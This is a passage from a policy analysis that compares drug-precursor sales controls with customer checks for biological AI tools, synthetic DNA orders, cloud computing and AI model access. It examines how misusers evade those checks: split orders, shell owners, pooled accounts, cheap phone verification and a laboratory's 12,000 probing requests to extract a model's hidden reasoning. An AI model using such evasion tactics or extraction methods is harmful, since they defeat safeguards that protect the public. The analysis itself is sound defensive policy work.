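Feldman and colleagues add a shared exclusion list, on which hosts record people or institutions they have banned for misuse so that other hosts can check. They argue that without the list, banned users could move to another platform and the ban would deter nobody. In the model from the first section, institutional vouching raises *L*, the cost of the logged route, while the exclusion list raises *S*, the cost of another supplier. The list is therefore one of the few measures in this field that act directly on displacement.

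The list can only contain people already caught, and it works only among hosts that join. A mistaken entry would also do far more damage than a mistaken ban, because it could shut a scientist out of every major tool at once. Yet Feldman and colleagues leave appeals to each host.

Nobody has tested the proposal in practice, but parts of it have a precedent in the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls access to dangerous pathogens in US laboratories. The federal government decides which pathogens to regulate and checks individuals against legal grounds for exclusion. The laboratory then decides who works with the pathogens.

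### NTI's managed access framework

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, published a different scheme a month earlier. For *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) interviewed developers, funders and other experts. They tied the strictness of each check to how dangerous the tool is and whether users can download it.

| Risk level | Example of a tool | To use it on the host's servers | To download the full model |
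|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | No check | No check |
| 2, low | General model of proteins or genomes, with no laboratory validation | No check | Identity and a legitimate affiliation |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a virus used in gene therapy | Identity and a legitimate affiliation | Also a reason to use the tool |
| 4, high | Trained on high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments | Also a reason to use the tool | Also a specific project that needs it |

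An institutional e-mail address may be enough to confirm a user's affiliation. If users must also show a legitimate reason for access, they may have to provide government ID or join a video call, and point to publications or other ties to science. To verify a specific project, the host checks grant documents or contacts a colleague who knows the plans.

Users on the host's servers face lighter checks because the host can watch for unusual requests and keep the tool's safeguards in place, whereas someone with a full copy can remove them. Licences at the two higher levels would forbid users from sharing the model, but a developer cannot recall a copy once it has leaked.

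The two schemes differ most in how they treat people not affiliated with an institution. NTI would let anyone use a level 2 tool on the host's servers, and would accept a reasonable explanation from people who lack the usual credentials. Feldman and colleagues would require nearly everyone to go through an institution, although they would ask less of institutions for low-risk tools. They would also keep biological tools from becoming open source, whereas NTI would release the least risky ones openly and let approved users download the rest.

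NTI's scheme is easier for users but leaves more work to the developer. A university group can check e-mail addresses, but staff turnover may make it hard to keep reviewing projects for years. Carter and Butchello therefore want funders to pay for shared platforms that would host the tools and check the users.

Microsoft and IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation, already use a tiered system of this kind. They studied whether AI-altered sequences could get past the screening of DNA orders. They judged some of the resulting data and tools too risky to release openly, so a customer check protects them.

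### How well bank rules work

Feldman and colleagues take their model from banks, which verify customers, monitor transactions, report suspicious ones to the authorities and share some information with each other. Banks have also faced smurfing for longer than pharmacies have. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and in the 1980s money launderers responded by splitting large sums into smaller deposits, a practice called structuring. Investigators called the couriers smurfs, after the cartoon characters. Congress made structuring a crime in 1986, so a depositor who splits a sum to avoid the report breaks the law even if the money was obtained legally.

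The reporting rule works like a system that tracks cold medicine sales to generate leads, since the bank accepts the deposit and reports it to the authorities. Banks' other checks can stop a transaction, but available estimates suggest that criminals keep nearly all of their money. In 2011, UNODC estimated that authorities seized or froze about 0.2% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. Europol, the EU's police agency, reported in 2016 that member states had ultimately confiscated 1.1% of estimated criminal profits. Ronald Pol's 2020 paper *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* estimated that the effect on criminal finances was below 0.1% and that compliance cost more than a hundred times the sum recovered.

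All these figures divide a known amount by a rough guess, because nobody knows how much criminal money there is. Even if the true total were only a fifth of Europol's estimate, criminals would have kept about 94% of their profits. Some of the confiscated money also came from ordinary police work done without help from the banks.

Defenders of the rules reply that seizures are the wrong measure because they leave out people who never tried to launder money, the higher fees that launderers charge, and crimes that police solved with bank records. Feldman and colleagues similarly note that regulators never expected perfect detection and want alerts that people can investigate. The reply is fair, and blocked cold medicine sales were a poor measure of deterrence for the same reason. But it doesn't show that the rules deter much. The sources that Feldman's team cites for the benefits are mainly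 regulators' manuals and guidance, which explain what the controls are meant to achieve. The paper's description of bank compliance as "a proven model" is therefore too strong.

Customer checks may stop a larger share of misuse in biology than in finance, even if authorities seize little laundered money. A launderer who loses 1% of the money can treat it as a business expense, whereas someone planning an attack may have to abandon the whole plan after one serious investigation. If a plan takes ten suspicious steps and reviewers have an independent 10% chance of noticing each one, they have about a 65% chance of noticing at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰), compared with 10% if the plan takes only one suspicious step.

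Banks can also learn which patterns suggest fraud, because they process enormous numbers of payments and deal with fraud every day. But an organization that hosts biological tools may never see a confirmed case of weapons work. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that hosts will have to tune their alarm thresholds by experience, but hosts may have very little experience to draw on.

### Checking who orders synthetic DNA

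A designed sequence can't infect anyone until somebody makes it. Laboratories commonly order DNA online from gene synthesis companies, which build and ship it. This is the closest biology comes to a pharmacy sale, because the seller supplies a physical product to a named customer and can refuse the order. The company also sees the exact sequence, so it can screen both the order and the buyer.

For most of the gene synthesis industry's history, these checks were voluntary. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the first screening software to the mid-2000s and the first US government guidance to 2010. In 2006, a supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without adequate vetting (Mehta and Hopkins). Leading companies later agreed on common standards through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, partly to stop buyers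 from trying suppliers until they found one that did not screen.

For high-risk orders, some gene synthesis companies already check customers more strictly than NTI proposes for the most dangerous AI tools. They often ask for proof that the customer's institution is legitimate and a signed approval from its biosafety officer. The extra strictness makes sense because the customer will receive actual DNA.

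On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that makes DNA screening a condition of federal funding. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, scientists with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify customers, screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA), report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. New machines will have to run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised.

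Under stop-sale systems for cold medicine, investigators lost leads when sales were refused. The screening systems can avoid this because they must report flagged orders to authorities such as the FBI.

The policy leaves out people who don't take federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* (2026) estimates that 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes suppliers will find it simpler to screen everyone, according to the Chinese news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). But a supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

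The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, a Senate bill from Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would close this gap by covering every company that sells synthetic DNA or synthesisers in the United States. A second bill is before the House of Representatives. The European Commission has proposed rules for the whole EU market, and Mehta and Hopkins compare these rules with measures elsewhere.

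| Measure | Who must screen | Main penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US policy | Suppliers to federally funded life scientists | Researchers and institutions can lose funding for up to five years | In full force from October 2027 |
| US Senate bill | All suppliers to the US market | Up to $500,000 for a person, $750,000 for an organisation | Introduced in January 2026 |
| EU Biotech Act | All companies that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | Up to 5% of annual global revenue | Proposed in December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 |
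| UK guidance | Nobody, since it is voluntary | None | Published in October 2024 |

Large DNA companies have backed stricter rules, unlike cold medicine makers. Senator Cotton's office lists Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks among the bill's supporters. These companies have a commercial reason to support a rule for everyone, because they compete with firms that save money by skipping the checks.

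### Split orders and suppliers that do not screen

A buyer can divide an order among several companies, just as smurfs divided cold medicine purchases among pharmacies. When Esvelt's group tested suppliers with split and disguised orders, most shipped the material.

The Senate bill would create a counterpart to NPLEx. Suppliers could send information about potentially dangerous orders to a shared system that looks for split orders and is designed to protect customers' privacy. This would be harder than what NPLEx did, which was only to add up grams under one identity, because different buyers may order pieces of the same sequence and the system would have to recognise that the pieces belong together. Companies regard their customers' designs as trade secrets, so they are unlikely to join unless the privacy protection works.

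Information sharing is even weaker across borders. Mehta and Hopkins report that mistrust between the United States and China can discourage companies from exchanging information about suspicious customers. China has no national screening rule, though two of its big suppliers, BGI and Tsingke, belong to the international consortium.

Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) found in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. The largest suppliers commonly screen their orders, so this does not mean that most DNA goes unscreened. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders, because foreign companies that want American customers would have to comply.

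For a determined buyer, though, the number of companies that don't screen matters more than their share of sales. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If 80% screened and 90% of those recognised a dangerous order, a buyer who picked a supplier at random would still have a 28% chance of getting it. A buyer who knew which suppliers didn't screen would have a much better chance.

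Sentinel Bio wants to keep would-be attackers uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through. The new US policy could make that harder, because the government will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Scientists need the list to know where they may buy. A company's absence from it wouldn't prove that the company skips screening, but it would help attackers narrow their search.

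### Researchers without an institution

Feldman and colleagues see little reason for people outside research institutions to use tools that could help design a pandemic pathogen. They argue that most designs have no practical effect without laboratory work, which usually requires an institution. An independent researcher could still gain access if an institution agreed to sponsor them.

Sponsors would have little to gain, however, and could lose their own access if the outsider misused the tool, so many would probably refuse strangers. Feldman and colleagues propose treating a refusal as a sign that the applicant may be risky, but it could equally mean that the applicant lacks connections. People at new or poorly funded organisations, particularly in the Global South, are most likely to suffer, and several of NTI's interviewees asked for flexible criteria for this reason. The Senate bill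 would slightly increase their disadvantage by allowing faster reviews for universities and other established customers.

Some scientists with good credentials may also stay away. One of NTI's interviewees said researchers might hesitate to identify themselves for fear that their interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

### Insiders who pass every check

Customer checks are weakest against a qualified scientist at a respected institution who has a legitimate project and harmful intentions. This person can pass all three of Feldman's tiers by requesting only what the project could plausibly require. Feldman and colleagues concede that no access control fully solves this problem.

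In the best-known American case, the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins died in 2008 before any trial, and a later National Academies review found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, almost any vetting scheme would have approved the attacker.

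Insiders can limit the benefit of checks even if they are rare. Suppose 20 people want to misuse a tool and two of them are insiders, each ten times as likely to succeed as an outsider. Checks that stop all 18 outsiders remove 90% of the would-be misusers but only 47% of the risk (18/38, counting each insider as ten outsiders).

A record of use may deter insiders more than vetting does, because they have careers to lose and know that investigators could trace their requests to them. It would not deter someone who expects the misuse to look like ordinary research, or who doesn't care about being identified.

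Governments pose a related problem because they can set up genuine-looking institutions that vouch for their own staff. Feldman and colleagues say their scheme mainly deters people acting alone, and hope that the methods banks use to uncover hidden owners could help against state-backed fronts.

### Tools that anyone can download

None of these checks apply to someone who runs an open-weight biological model privately. Feldman and colleagues suggest that the US government use funding conditions or export controls to keep the most capable new models on hosted services, but the government can't withdraw models that people have already downloaded.

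For users of those models, the first check may come when they buy DNA. Gene synthesis is therefore a better place for a mandatory check than any single AI tool, because a check there covers designs from every tool as well as designs made without AI. It would still miss some cases. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the US policy covers only new benchtop machines, while many older ones remain in use, and that scientists can alter DNA without ordering it. She therefore also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate.

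## Customer checks for cloud computing

Developers of large AI models all need thousands of specialised chips, just as users of different biological AI tools all need DNA. Many developers rent these chips from cloud companies. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) propose that the US government require cloud companies to verify the customers who rent the most.

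### Why cloud companies could do the checking

Few developers can afford their own data centres, and only a few companies rent out enough advanced chips to train a leading model. Egan and Heim's examples include Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. Renting that many chips costs tens of millions of dollars, so the customer usually has to negotiate with sales staff, who may already check that the customer can pay.

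Cloud companies charge by the chip-hour, so they can estimate how much computing a customer has done without reading any of the customer's data. If a customer rents *N* chips for *t* seconds, and each chip can perform *s* operations a second but is busy only a fraction *u* of the time, the total is

*C* = *N* × *t* × *s* × *u*.

Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If 10,000 of them run for 60 days and are busy 40% of the time, they perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used roughly that many to train GPT-4, its leading model in 2023.

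A cloud company can also cut off a customer at any time, whereas a government cannot recall an exported chip. For this reason, Egan and Heim prefer customer checks and restrictions on specific customers to a complete ban on Chinese companies.

### Two proposals and a rule

| Measure | Whose identity matters | Threshold | Main duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's scheme | Anyone renting very large amounts of computing power | About as much as GPT-4's training took | Verify customers and their owners, keep records, report high-risk customers | Proposed in 2023 |
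| US Commerce Department's draft rule | All foreign customers of US cloud companies | None for identity checks | Verify customers and their owners, keep records, report the training of large models | Proposed in January 2024, not final a year later |
| US rule on data centres | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo | 12 million units of processing performance | Get a licence | In force since 19 November 2026 |

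Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a customer nearing the threshold would provide proof of incorporation, the names of its directors and owners, and a general description of the project. The cloud company would record whether it approved or refused the customer. It would also monitor use, with warnings at perhaps 50% and 80% of the threshold, and end access if the customer crossed the threshold without having been checked. Egan and Heim expected only a handful of models to be large enough to reach it.

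The Commerce Department's draft rule of January 2024 was much broader. It would have required US cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify every foreign customer, even one renting a single small server, and to report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. A 2023 executive order had set a provisional threshold for such models of 10²⁶ training operations, about five times the estimated number for GPT-4. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, before the department had finalised the rule. The identity checks were based on a separate 2021 order, which Trump left in place, but later US rules dealt with cloud customers through export controls on chips.

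Those controls had left a large gap. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, decided in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one in another country.

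A January 2026 rule partly addressed this. According to the Federal Register, companies applying to export certain advanced chips must show that the recipient uses "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. They must also list remote users that are in China or seven other places, or that have an ultimate parent company there.

The November rule goes further by requiring suppliers to get a licence to provide advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to give Chinese companies more computing power than the threshold allows. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the rule applies when somebody changes the use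 of chips that a data centre already has. Suppliers and data centres therefore have to identify their customers' parent companies to know whether they need a licence.

The rule is also meant to limit displacement to other countries. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports. The recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are also exempt. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions.

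### How a threshold works as a cap

The November threshold limits how much computing power a customer can use at one time. BIS measures a chip's processing performance by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so 12 million units equal roughly 760 H100s. At the 40% use assumed above, those chips would take about two years to match GPT-4's training run.

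Egan and Heim's threshold is instead based on total operations, just as the monthly cap on cold medicine is based on total grams. A customer who kept running 760 chips would eventually reach it, but could stay below the November threshold indefinitely. Both thresholds will also need revision because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so Egan and Heim recommend regular reviews.

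A customer that wanted 10,000 H100s without a licence would have to divide them among at least 14 data centres. This is much harder than buying cold medicine from 14 pharmacies. Chips that train one model must constantly exchange data, so developers prefer to keep them close together. The November rule also adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which share work and data over a network, so connecting the 14 sites for one training run could put the customer back over the threshold. Splitting is easier for work that needs little communication between sites, such as running many copies of a finished model.

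If a customer uses data centres owned by different companies, none of those companies sees the customer's total use. Egan and Heim suggest that the companies share customer information, perhaps with a cryptographic method that reveals only the customers two companies have in common. They warn that US antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors, and ask the government for guidance.

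Customers may not start splitting their demand until the government enforces the rule. Egan and Heim report that US banks widely ignored the duty to report large cash transactions from 1972 until 1985, when the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Banks then reported far more transactions, and customers became more evasive. A lack of visible evasion in the November rule's first months would therefore be weak evidence of how well the threshold works.

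### Finding the beneficial owner

A threshold only works if the cloud company can tell when several names belong to one customer. Egan and Heim propose that it identify each customer's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately control the business. They use the US Treasury's definition, which covers anyone who owns at least 25% of a company or exercises substantial control over it. If five partners each own 20%, none meets the ownership test, so the cloud company has to work out who makes the decisions.

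The November rule instead depends on where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. This is easier to check, and it makes subsidiaries less useful for evasion, because a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company still counts as Chinese. But a company that Chinese investors own directly and run from Singapore might pass. The rule also covers computing power supplied "for" a Chinese company. That should include power supplied through an intermediary, if someone discovers whom the intermediary serves.

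Public records are of limited help in checking customers. Egan and Heim hoped that a US register of company owners, due to start in 2024, would expose shell companies, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. Cloud companies can't protect themselves by not checking their customers, because US export law treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

Even the headquarters test has caused confusion. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says the test has applied to shipments of advanced chips since November 2023. Another firm, Crowell & Moring (2026), explains that the government's 2025 decision not to enforce a later rule left doubt about whether the test still covered Chinese subsidiaries abroad. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it did.

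Two cases show why ownership matters, though neither has led to a public finding of guilt. In July 2026 the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with restricted Nvidia chips and using such chips in Thailand, probably for training. Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Acquiring the servers without a licence would have broken the existing rule, but according to Wiley, renting the chips would not have. The November rule treats some earlier rentals more strictly, and Morrison Foerster calls that treatment contestable.

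The other case concerns Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that the company is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. If the suspicion is correct, a check that stopped at Megaspeed would have identified a Singapore business but not the Chinese companies using the chips.

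### Early effects on Chinese laboratories

Moonshot had been looking for other suppliers before the November rule. Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, reported on 6 November that the company wanted to use Nvidia chips in Europe. Because the rule applies worldwide, moving from Asia to Europe would not avoid its threshold.

In the week BIS announced the rule, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for access to Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The timing suggests the rule stopped the deal. It is not yet known whether Moonshot will find the computing power elsewhere.

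Moonshot also reportedly expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) reports that another Chinese laboratory, Z.AI, may release its GLM-5.5 model in 2027 instead of November 2026.

The rule is unlikely to be the only cause of the delays. Moonshot had already paused new subscriptions in July because it was short of computing power (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the delays partly to American companies' efforts to stop distillation. The forecasts also come from unnamed sources. Much of the existing supply may still be available, because data centres that already served Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

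Measuring the effect will be difficult even then. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes that BIS did not quantify the computing power involved. Without knowing how much computing power Chinese companies rented before the rule, researchers can't easily tell how much of it those companies lost or replaced.

### Whether the rule only buys time

Critics argue that restricting computing power only delays Chinese developers. In 2023, Egan and Heim made a related objection to a complete ban, warning that China would concentrate on its own chips or find access elsewhere while American companies lost business. The United States would also lose information, since an American cloud company can measure what its customers use but knows nothing about a data centre in China that runs on Chinese chips. Egan and Heim's scheme would let American companies keep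 track of more of these customers, much as a lead-generating system does with buyers of cold medicine.

The objection is strongest if the aim is to keep China permanently behind, but even a temporary delay could reduce misuse of AI while it lasts. Misusers who cannot pass an American company's identity check can turn to open-weight models, many of which come from Chinese laboratories such as Moonshot. If those laboratories release new models half as often, checks on the strongest American models stay useful for longer. The benefit will shrink if Chinese chips improve quickly, and lawful users of open-weight models will also have to wait longer for new ones.

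### Misuse that cloud companies cannot see

Most of the misuse that AI companies report takes far too little computing power for a cloud company to notice. A server with eight H100s reaches only about 1% of the November threshold, yet it can run many open-weight models, and someone could use it to write malicious software or remove a model's safeguards. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some small, specialised models already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons, and they leave those risks to other safeguards.

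Cloud companies also see little of how customers use their chips. They know how many a customer rents and for how long, but privacy agreements usually prevent them from examining the work, and some offer "confidential" computing that makes examining it technically impossible. Running a popular chatbot can take as many chips as training a new model. Egan and Heim think that the arrangement of the chips and the pattern of network traffic could help distinguish the two, but a company couldn't tell from either whether a biology model was for vaccines or weapons.

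A developer with its own chips has no cloud company to check it. Egan and Heim suggest that large technology companies might have to keep similar records of their internal use. That would be practical for a few well-known firms, but much harder for a government laboratory abroad.

The person who misuses a model is often not the cloud company's customer. The attacker who raided South Korean banks apparently reached DeepSeek's model through a reseller. A company renting chips to DeepSeek or the reseller would have known the identity of that business but not of the attacker. Even if a cloud company correctly verifies a developer and the developer trains a model for lawful purposes, anyone can misuse the model once the developer releases the model's files.

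## Where the comparison with drug precursors holds and where it breaks

Pharmacies, AI companies, DNA suppliers and cloud companies all check customers, but they differ in what they check and what they limit. The table compares the four drug cases with the four AI cases.

| Case | What the seller checks | What the rule caps | Whether sellers share records | Where misuse went | What people measured |
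|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper logbooks, United States | Photo ID and a signature, in most states | Grams per day and per month | No | Imported methamphetamine | 36% fewer laboratories, no measurable fall in use |
| Real-time tracking, United States | Photo ID | The same grams, across shops, and in some states grams per year | Yes | More buyers, false IDs and later imports | More laboratories in the first states, fewer after strict annual caps |
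| Real-time tracking, Australia | Photo ID and the reason for buying | Packet size; otherwise the pharmacist decides | Yes, among pharmacies that take part | Probably imports and other states | Fewer frequent buyers, no clear fall in laboratories |
| Prescription rules, Oregon and Mississippi | Medical need | Whatever the prescriber allows | Partly | Neighbouring states and imports | 50% to 77% fewer laboratories in Mississippi, little effect in Oregon |
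| ID checks and request logs at AI companies | ID for some users, and purpose for trusted access | Mainly which abilities a customer can use | Mostly no | Largely unknown | Bans and selected cases |
| Distillation and resold accounts | Account and payment details, and ID on suspicion | Mainly what one account can do before a ban | Mostly no | New accounts, resellers and other models | Accounts and exchanges that companies detected |
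| Biological AI tools and synthetic DNA | Institution, purpose and the DNA sequence | Nothing | Only in proposals | Unknown, but many suppliers do not screen | Test orders |
| Cloud computing | The customer and its parent company | Computing power at one time | No | Chinese laboratories looked for chips in other countries | One cancelled deal and forecasts of delay |

Only the drug cases have estimates of what would have happened without the rule. The evidence from the AI cases is mostly counts of detected misuse. Predictions about AI logging therefore rely on the drug results, and they are reliable only to the extent that the drug and AI cases are alike.

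### Patterns that carry over

A cap on each identity rewards pooling, whatever the product. How much it rewards pooling depends on how easily the pieces go back together. Ten people's cold medicine makes one pile, and ten accounts' answers make one set of training data. Fragments of DNA need laboratory work to join, and chips spread over 14 data centres are hard to use for training one model. If *J* is the cost of joining what *n* identities obtained, the cost of the logged route becomes

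*L* = *n*(*c* + *pF*) + *J*.

*J* is close to zero for medicine and distillation, but for cloud computing it may be the largest part of the cost of splitting, so a cap can deter splitting there even if extra identities are cheap.

Logs are weak whenever companies keep them separate. Suppose a distiller divides its accounts evenly among four AI companies that do not compare records. Each company then holds only about a sixteenth of the possible pairs of accounts, so analysts at all four could link only about a quarter of the pairs in total. Pharmacies in most US states solved this problem with a shared database, which AI companies mostly lack. This makes AI logging weaker for now, but companies could close the gap by comparing their records, as the NSA, CISA and FBI have urged.

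Other suppliers also limit what a rule can achieve, and some products are harder to replace than others. Giommoni and colleagues report that after a 2006 US restriction on a chemical used to make cocaine, the price of cocaine doubled and the share of Americans who had used it in the past year fell by 32%. Cocaine use recovered little or not at all over the eight years researchers followed it. Methamphetamine controls typically worked for four months to two years. Displacement can also make matters worse. After Canada tightened its rules in 2003, methamphetamine in the United States became purer, which the reviewers attribute to Mexican producers filling the gap.

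The number of bans is as poor a measure of misuse as the number of refused sales. Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, but the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts. In a quarterly total, the bans would look like nearly 5,000 successes, even though the copying continued.

### Misuse that needs millions of requests

The quantity a misuser needs, *Q*, is very large for distillation. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 each. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

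Suppose Anthropic had capped every account at 100 exchanges a day. The operators would have needed 30,000 accounts to keep up their peak rate, raising their bill from $280,000 to $2.4 million at the invented cost of $80 per identity. With their original 3,500 accounts, they would have needed about 14 months to collect 151 million exchanges, and the copied abilities would have been old by the end. The cap would also have restricted honest programmers, whose tools can send hundreds of requests in an hour.

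The same arithmetic applies to bulk fraud. Anthropic describes a company whose dating apps used Claude to play invented people. Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, and the characters talked to at least 25,000 people. With a cap of 100 messages a day per account, the company would have needed about 1,700 accounts, which would have cost roughly $135,000.

An identity can cost much less than $80 if the check is weak. Many websites confirm that a new user has a phone by texting a code, and sellers offer to pass this check for a fee. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports the average fee in the year to July 2025. The last column shows the total cost of the 30,000 accounts in the example.

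| Country | Average price per check | Price of 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $147,900 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $97,200 |
| United States | $0.26 | $7,800 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $3,000 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $2,400 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. This is some evidence that identity checks make fake accounts more expensive, but the average prices do not separate the two causes, cover hundreds of websites rather than AI companies in particular, and leave out payment cards and everything else an account needs. After Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, sellers adapted by suspending Russian numbers and continuing to offer numbers from other countries.

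Running thousands of accounts makes discovery likely. If each of 3,500 accounts has an independent 0.1% chance of exposing the campaign, the chance that at least one does is 97%. But discovery deters only if a penalty follows. Police can arrest a smurf who buys precursors in small amounts, whereas an AI laboratory in China that is caught loses its accounts and buys more. For this kind of misuser, the probability of discovery, *p*, can be high while the penalty, *F*, stays low.

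AI companies can also reduce *V*, the value of what the misuser gets. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers so that copied answers are less useful. Claude now summarises its internal reasoning, which Anthropic says makes stolen transcripts less useful for training. Some American pharmacies did something similar when they switched to cold medicine that is harder to convert into methamphetamine. Unlike that medicine, altered answers carry the risk that a wrongly suspected customer gets a worse product without knowing it.

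### Misuse that needs one answer

Someone who needs only one dangerous answer has a *Q* near 1. One account is enough whether the cap is ten requests a day or 10,000, so the cap adds nothing to the $80.

Longer projects can fit within one account as well. Anthropic describes a scientist who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning virus research, and another person who drafted an entire grant application in about an hour. Anthropic does not claim that either intended harm, but someone who did could have worked at the same pace without approaching a cap designed for distillers.

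Several proposed checks would miss such a person because they use volume to decide whom to verify. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company framework that applies KYC checks to "users with high output needs" and limits how often they can send requests. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would have cloud companies refuse unverified customers only above a threshold. But *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) says weapons work may not need an exceptionally large amount of computing power. It recommends asking customers how they will use the chips and comparing their answers with company records, but only as one layer of enforcement.

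To deter a misuser who needs only one answer, a company has to make the first identity expensive, the answer hard to get, or the person afraid of being traced. Suppose the answer is worth $50,000 to the misuser (this figure and those below are invented).

| Measure | Assumption | Cost to the misuser |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check and cap | $30 for an identity and a 1% chance of a $5,000 penalty | $80 |
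| Refusal | The model refuses 99% of attempts, and the company closes an account after five refusals | About $1,600 |
| Fear of being traced | $30 for an identity and a 10% chance of a penalty as bad as losing $500,000 | $50,030 |
| Vetting | A believable organisation costs $20,000 to set up, and one application in four succeeds | About $80,000 |

Refusal forces the misuser to make many attempts. Five attempts per account have a 4.9% chance of producing an answer, so the misuser needs about 20 accounts on average. At $80 each, these cost only about $1,600 in total. If each account also required vetting, the total would be about $1.6 million, far more than with refusal or vetting alone.

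The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but people learn from their failures. Anthropic reports that one laboratory sent over 12,000 test requests to find ways to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. Claude's safeguards stopped the vast majority, but the laboratory used the few successes in a larger campaign. A company therefore needs to notice failed attempts early, and a request log can help.

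Fear of being traced would do little to stop someone who expects to die in an attack or who works for a government that approves of the project.

Strict checks on a narrow subject need not burden many customers. Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of requests, and that an ordinary identity check costs under $2 per user. The share of users affected could be higher, since people who ask about pathogens only occasionally would still need verification. Checking someone's biosafety qualifications would cost more than checking a passport.

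### Copying, purpose and distance

A methamphetamine maker uses up each box of medicine and has to buy more, so every batch gives a pharmacist another chance to refuse the sale and police another chance to trace the buyer. But any number of people can use the same answer from an AI model. If someone spends $80,000 getting past a vetting process and shares the answer with 1,000 others, the cost is $80 per person, no more than the price of an unvetted account. Anthropic found that the Chinese company SenseTime had bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude to train its own models, so SenseTime did not need an account to get those answers.

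Copying greatly weakens the case for AI logging, especially for knowledge that stays dangerous. It matters less for information that goes out of date, such as code that exploits a software flaw, which loses much of its value once people install the fix.

Request logs have an advantage over sales logs because they show what the customer asked for. Anthropic discovered a planned virus experiment at a military research institute through requests to Claude, even though the application described the scientists as civilians.

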